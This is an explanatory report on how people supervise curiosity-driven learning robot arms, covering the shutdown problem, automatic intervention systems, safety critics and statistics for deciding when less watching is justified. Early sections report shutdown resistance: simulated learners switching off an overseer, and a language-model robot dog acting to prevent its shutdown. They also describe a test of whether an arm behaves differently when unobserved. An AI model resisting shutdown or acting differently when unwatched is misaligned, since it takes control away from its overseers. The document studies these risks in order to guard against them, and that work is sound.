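Designers can also change the robot's incentive. One method, which the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls indifference, adjusts the reward so that a shutdown makes no difference to the robot. The example arm would receive a reward of 10 whenever a stop ends the run. But if its curiosity reward later falls to 0.5 per step, continuing is worth only 5, so the arm gains by getting stopped. The shutdown reward would have to fall along with the curiosity reward. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and at each step the robot chooses between acting alone and deferring to a person.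 Its incentive to defer comes from learned rewards rather than uncertainty about human wishes. This seems to suit a curious robot better, although somebody has to supply the rewards.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that under certain conditions, agents that do better if nobody presses their shutdown button will try to prevent the press, and agents that do worse will press it themselves. The paper questions how much follows from this theorem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets the goal of a robot that neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown and still works well the rest of the time.

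In a simulation from *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a "mother" could interrupt a learner's reward, and the learner could switch her off. Doing so took one step and then left its reward $r$ uninterrupted, which was worth

$$\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}$$

or 9 with the example arm's numbers. At one high setting of the learner's own reward, all five runs of each version labelled "STOP" frequently switched the mother off, while the versions labelled "correction" almost never did. This suggests that the form of an intervention matters as well as its frequency, but it is a result about one simulated world.

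Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tested a different kind of robot, a robot dog controlled by a language model. The model acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour in simulation but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier, purely virtual test by Palisade and found that the resistance vanished once the instructions gave shutdown priority, so the model had apparently been trying to finish its task. A curious arm has no task to finish or instructions to misread, so the robot dog's behaviour is weak evidence of what the arm would do.

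A laboratory can run a more relevant test on its own arm. With learning switched off and a barrier in place, the technician runs the trained policy 100 times while standing in the camera's view and 100 times while out of sight. The stop button works throughout. If the arm reaches for the edge twice in the first set and 30 times in the second, the stops have taught it to avoid the edge mainly when the technician is visible.

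## Deciding when the robot needs less watching

Someone has to watch the arm for as long as it learns. At 20 actions a second, the 25,000 steps that Huang and colleagues gave each method on their real hand would take about 21 minutes, which one person can easily watch, while 500,000 steps would take about 7 hours. Repeating SelMo's simulated arm training on hardware would take 69 eight-hour shifts. Curiosity-driven learning has no set end point, so the robot's owner will eventually want to watch it less.

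### Where the supervisor's hours go

Papers usually measure human effort as the share of steps during which a person steers the robot. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), that share fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. In a study of eight people by Teegavarapu and colleagues, it was about 20% overall, or 40,000 of 200,000 steps. These figures understate the effort because the supervisor also has to watch the robot when not steering it.

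The share also varies between experiments. In *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a person steered for 49.8% of steps while an arm learned to fold a towel with HIL-SERL. In *UniIntervene++*, a follow-up from the same laboratory with the same model of arm, the figure for the same task and method was 76.6%. Part of the difference may come from the operators. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices step in early, while more experienced people wait until the robot runs into an obstacle. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that the robot has become safer, since the supervisor may have become more patient or more tired.

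Dividing the work of supervision can save labour. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots. One did all the steering from a remote station. The other watched the robots from the floor, called for takeovers and reset the scenes. The robots reached success rates of 80–95% on four tasks, but they started from policies that already produced roughly the right behaviour. *HELP* also defines human efficiency by success and throughput, which leaves out harm.

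There is little direct evidence on fatigue. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people who operated a distant robot reported about 15% more mental demand in their second session, which may be a sign of fatigue. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 people controlled a robotic arm while doing a monitoring task. They rated their workload at 18 out of 100 with gaze-assisted control and 33 with a joystick. Their accuracy and speed at the monitoring task hardly changed, so a supervisor who feels less burdened isn't necessarily more watchful. Neither study had people watch a learning robot for a whole shift.

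### UniIntervene: stepping in when progress stalls

UniIntervene (June 2026) takes over most of the steering that a person does in HIL-SERL. It works like this:

1. A network trained on recorded successes and failures gives each moment a value $V$, which runs from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at completion.
2. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, receives the camera image, the instruction and the action the robot is about to take. It predicts the next moment and estimates how far recent progress has fallen short.
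3. If the shortfall is too large, the program searches a memory of 120 to 240 past situations for the one most like the present.
4. A recovery policy steers the arm towards the better state that followed in that earlier case, and then the robot's own policy continues.

The shortfall covers the last eight steps, with recent ones counting more:

$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\big(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

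where $\Delta V$ is the change in value over one step and 0.005 is the least progress the designers expect. An arm stuck at $V = 0.3$ for eight steps has a shortfall of 0.02, and any positive forecast triggers a recovery. If the arm were gaining 0.02 per step, $R$ would be about −0.06 and the program would leave it alone.

UniIntervene is designed to prevent wasted effort, not harm. If an arm is heading for a technician's hand but still making progress on its task, $R$ stays negative and UniIntervene doesn't intervene. Deng and colleagues consider slow, unproductive exploration the main drawback of this kind of training, and they leave unsafe situations to a person.

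The tests used a UR7e arm on five tasks: picking out a toy-sized eggplant from other objects, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. HIL-SERL succeeded in 81% of final test runs, with a person steering for 34.3% of training steps. Adding UniIntervene raised success to 88% and cut human steering to 14.6% of steps. A third method, which tries to predict failures, reached 77% with human steering at 24.6%. It struggled when a failed attempt looked almost the same as a successful one, such as when a memory module was not quite in its slot.

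People gave 20 demonstrations per task and took over whenever the arm did something unsafe or unfamiliar. The towel task still needed a person for 24.1% of steps, and tube insertion succeeded in only 70% of test runs. Deng and colleagues warn that recovery is less reliable for failures that the memory doesn't cover, and a curious robot would keep producing such failures.

### UniIntervene++: learning when to give control back

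UniIntervene learns when to step in before training starts and doesn't change afterwards, so its judgement can become outdated as the robot improves. UniIntervene++ (October 2026) learns during training instead. A scheduler repeatedly chooses among three controllers:

- the robot's own policy
- a controller that steers towards a point on a successful demonstration
- a program of basic movements for the task, such as opening the gripper, lining it up and closing it

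The scheduler receives the task reward minus a small penalty for each use of the second or third controller, so it learns to use them only when they help. If the robot always had help, there would be no way to see what it can do alone, so the scheduler also reserves periods when the robot's own policy has to work unaided. These periods get longer after the arm makes enough progress along the demonstrated path several times in a row without straying too far. They get shorter if the arm strays too far or there is a safety failure.

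On five tasks similar to those in the earlier paper, UniIntervene++ succeeded in 89.7% of test runs, compared with 83.7% for both HIL-SERL and UniIntervene. A person steered for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL and 18.8% for UniIntervene. Automatic controllers did most of the correcting, and the robot was under some kind of intervention for 56% of steps on average.

The 0.77% figure can easily mislead someone scheduling supervisors. The longest task, moving a ring, took 82,000 steps, or 131 minutes, and a person steered for 0.3% of them, about 24 seconds. But the takeovers came mainly when the immature policy entered unsafe states, and nobody could have known beforehand when that would happen, so someone had to be ready throughout.

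The automatic help again mostly reduced wasted effort. It also depended on people who understood the task well enough to program it. The researchers tried two tasks without the program of basic movements, and the robot failed every test on both. A robot with no task would have neither that program nor a demonstrated path to measure its progress against.

### AutoSERL: one demonstration in place of corrections

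Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replace corrections during training with a single recorded demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL (July 2026), follows simple geometric rules:

1. A person steers the arm through the task once, keeping clear of obstacles. They mark two points on the recorded path, a safe point and a point where the arm is in stable contact with the object.
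2. During training, a window moves forward along the recorded path. If the arm is more than 2 cm from the nearest position in the window, the program moves it back to within half a centimetre, unless that would take it backwards along the path.
3. If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps between the two marked points, the program moves it to the safe point and replays the recorded movement from there.
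4. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions, all help stops for good.

Liu and colleagues tried this on six tasks with fixed starting positions. AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test runs of each task. SERL, the version of HIL-SERL without human takeovers, had 20 demonstrations and the same training time, but succeeded in 20 of 50 runs with the USB plug, 6 with the correction tape and none on the other four tasks. The table shows how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL took to reach 50 out of 50.

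| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Insert a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Pull open a drawer | 45 | 45 |

AutoSERL mainly prevents wasted effort. It also offers some protection against harm because the recorded path avoids fixed obstacles, though not a hand that wasn't there during the recording. In the plug tasks, the arm could move only 3 cm to either side of its starting position, which also limited the damage it could do. Liu and colleagues report success and training time but don't count collisions.

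The training still needed people to mark by hand whether an attempt had succeeded. Liu and colleagues give operator fatigue as a reason for automating corrections, but they didn't measure it.

The rules also have gaps. When Liu and colleagues removed the third rule, the robot did worse than with no help at all, because the second rule led it into near-failures and left it there. In the UniIntervene++ tests, AutoSERL needed a person for 14.3% of steps. In one run, the gripper closed without catching the ring, and the program guided the empty gripper along the rest of the path. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one recording can't cover tasks that fail in many different ways. AutoSERL is also a poor match for a curious robot, which would have little to discover within 2 cm of a recorded path.

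### SEVI: estimating danger and doubt

SEVI (October 2026) is the only one of the four systems built mainly to prevent harm. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, check each action before the robot carries it out. A network called the safety critic estimates the risk that the action will lead to a violation, either now or later:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')$$

Here $c$ is 1 if a violation happens at this step and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The later risk is an average over what may follow. A violation certain to happen 42 steps from now gives a risk of $0.99^{42}$, or about 0.66.

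The critic also estimates how much evidence it has for its forecast. Along with the risk, it outputs three numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which give its uncertainty:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{\nu\,(\alpha - 1)}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 3$, weak evidence ($\nu = 1$) gives an uncertainty of 0.5, and doubling the evidence ($\nu = 2$) lowers it to 0.25. For the physical task, SEVI overrides the robot if the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. A separate recovery policy then moves the arm towards safety and returns control. The check takes 2.6 milliseconds, far less than the 0.7 seconds an alert person needs to react.

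The physical task was to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a computer's motherboard. Pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas of the board counted as unsafe. Shithil and Liu trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions.

| Method | Success after training | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, with no safety check | 71% | 56 |
| An earlier kind of safety critic, which estimates risk only | 68% | 35 |
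| SEVI using risk only | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI using risk and uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

The uncertainty estimate halved the number of unsafe events and helped the robot learn the task better. But 15 events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes. In separate tests, the critic missed 18% of unsafe runs under familiar conditions and 43% after the researchers added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables. Shithil and Liu offer no guarantee against violations, and their safety rules concern a motherboard, with no person within the robot's reach.

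SEVI also moved a lot of human work to the period before training. People recorded 50 successful demonstrations and steered the arm out of trouble 200 times to train the recovery policy. They marked the moment of failure in recordings and used another 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set the two thresholds.

Curiosity would probably conflict with SEVI. A disagreement reward sends the robot to places where its world models are uncertain, while SEVI takes control where its critic is uncertain. The robot might spend much of its time being steered back to familiar states. Raising the uncertainty threshold would let it explore, but would sacrifice the part of SEVI that worked best. Safe-set methods, which confine curiosity to states or policies with good evidence of safety, handle this conflict better.

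### What a clean record proves

None of these systems removes the need for a supervisor, so somebody still has to decide when the robot has earned less attention. The obvious evidence is a long record without accidents. If each run has a probability $p$ of a dangerous event, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

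The last column of the table assumes that each run takes 30 seconds, including the reset.

| Watched runs with no dangerous event | 95% upper limit per run | Watching time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 25 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 hours |
| 29,956 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 250 hours |

AutoSERL's 50 successes out of 50 are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. Even with a limit of 1% per run, a robot working alone for a ten-hour night of 1,200 runs could cause about 12 dangerous events. At 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one event in the night would still be 11%. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a scratched block, but not if it is an injury.

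The count has to include every run in which the supervisor stepped in to prevent harm, because the robot would have caused the harm if left alone. A single counted event raises the number of runs needed to show a limit of 1 in 10,000 from 29,956 to about 47,400.

The supervisor can also use the same runs to build a warning system. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) asks the person only to end a run when it becomes unsafe. The system built from these stops is guaranteed to flag a chosen share of the policy's future errors. If the policy made an error in 2% of runs and the system flagged 95% of them, one run in 1,000 would contain an unflagged error. But guarantees of this kind, like the formula for clean runs, assume that future runs resemble past ones.

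### Why a curious robot's record expires

A curious robot breaks that assumption. Suppose a supervisor had watched SelMo's arm for 30,000 episodes without seeing it carry anything out of its workspace. The formula would have put the risk below 1 in 10,000 per episode, but about 10,000 episodes later the arm began doing it. The calculation would have been right for the earlier policy, but the learning algorithm had since changed it.

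Physical robots also make new kinds of mistakes as they explore. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes programs to control robots and turns each physical mistake into a rule for later programs. One robot swung the back of its base into a cabinet, so the agent began checking the area the base would sweep. The same robot then overloaded its wrist by lifting a bucket while squatting, and the operator had to suggest standing up first. On another robot, an unusual posture drove an elbow into a camera. Each rule should keep the agent from repeating a mistake, but it doesn't help the agent avoid different kinds.

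The simplest remedy is to switch learning off before counting test runs. In *Trial without Error*, switching off learning and removing randomness ended the Pong player's lapses. A laboratory can save a copy of the arm's policy, test the copy in 300 runs, and then let that copy work with less supervision. Those runs don't count as evidence for the version that is still learning. This approach suits an owner who wants to use what the robot has learned, but it doesn't reduce the supervision needed during learning.

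While the robot is learning, it makes more sense to test the parts that don't learn. A barrier, a force limit and a scanner that stops the arm behave the same way whatever the policy does. If the scanner stops the arm in all 300 of 300 staged entries, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. That result still applies if the policy changes, but not if the scanner or the places where people enter change.

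Even with learning switched off, some changes should restart the count:

- **New objects.** SEVI's critic went from missing 18% of unsafe runs to missing 43% when objects and cables changed, although the task stayed the same. A new object may also break in a way that the old ones couldn't.
- **A new room.** The camera sees a different background, the furniture stands elsewhere and people approach from other directions.
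- **A new reward.** This includes a change in the weights. Iten and colleagues' gripper rarely engaged with an object until touch counted in its curiosity reward. Changing the reward affects behaviour only through learning, so the count restarts with the next saved policy.
- **Repairs and new parts.** A different gripper or a tighter joint changes where the same command leads.

Software could help spot some of these changes. Shithil and Liu measured how far the critic's internal description of a scene lay from the descriptions of familiar scenes. Familiar runs scored about 1.2 on average, while runs with new objects or cable layouts scored above 8.5. A high score could trigger an automatic call to bring the supervisor back. A curious robot would probably set off this alarm often, because its reward encourages it to seek the unfamiliar.

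### How much watching is enough

The supervisor can check on the robot less often in stages, much as UniIntervene++ lengthens the time a robot works unaided. For a curiosity-driven arm behind a barrier, the first check might come after five minutes. If the arm has stayed within its force limit and is still handling the same objects, the next gap could be ten minutes, then twenty. Any dangerous event or unfamiliar behaviour would reset the gap to five minutes. These intervals are a judgement, and nobody appears to have tested them on a curiosity-driven robot.

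The rules should also be short. Zhao and colleagues concede that operators can't strictly follow even their own brief procedure for when to intervene.

| People within reach | Worst likely harm | Speed | Behaviour | Level of watching | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Injury | Up to 0.25 m/s | Learning or fixed | Hand on the switch, one person per robot | Speed: reaction times and usual practice. Staffing: judgement |
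| Yes | Injury | Faster | Learning or fixed | A supervisor isn't enough; the robot must slow or stop before anyone comes near | Reaction times, and the humanoid accidents of 2026 |
| No | Serious damage | Any | Learning | Constant watching, with a new person every half-hour | Half-hour shifts: Mackworth's experiment. The rest: judgement |
| No | Damage the owner can afford | Slow, with a force limit | Learning | One person for several robots, or frequent checks | Practice in AutoRT and HELP; check intervals: judgement |
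| No | Damage the owner can afford | Slow, with a force limit | Fixed, with 300 clean runs | Periodic checks | The 1% limit: statistics. Accepting it: judgement |

The fourth row applies to most of the time a curious robot operates, but the evidence for it is weak because neither AutoRT nor HELP involved a curious robot. A laboratory that uses this row should first remove anything it isn't willing to lose and lock the door, so that a missed event damages a gripper rather than injuring a colleague.
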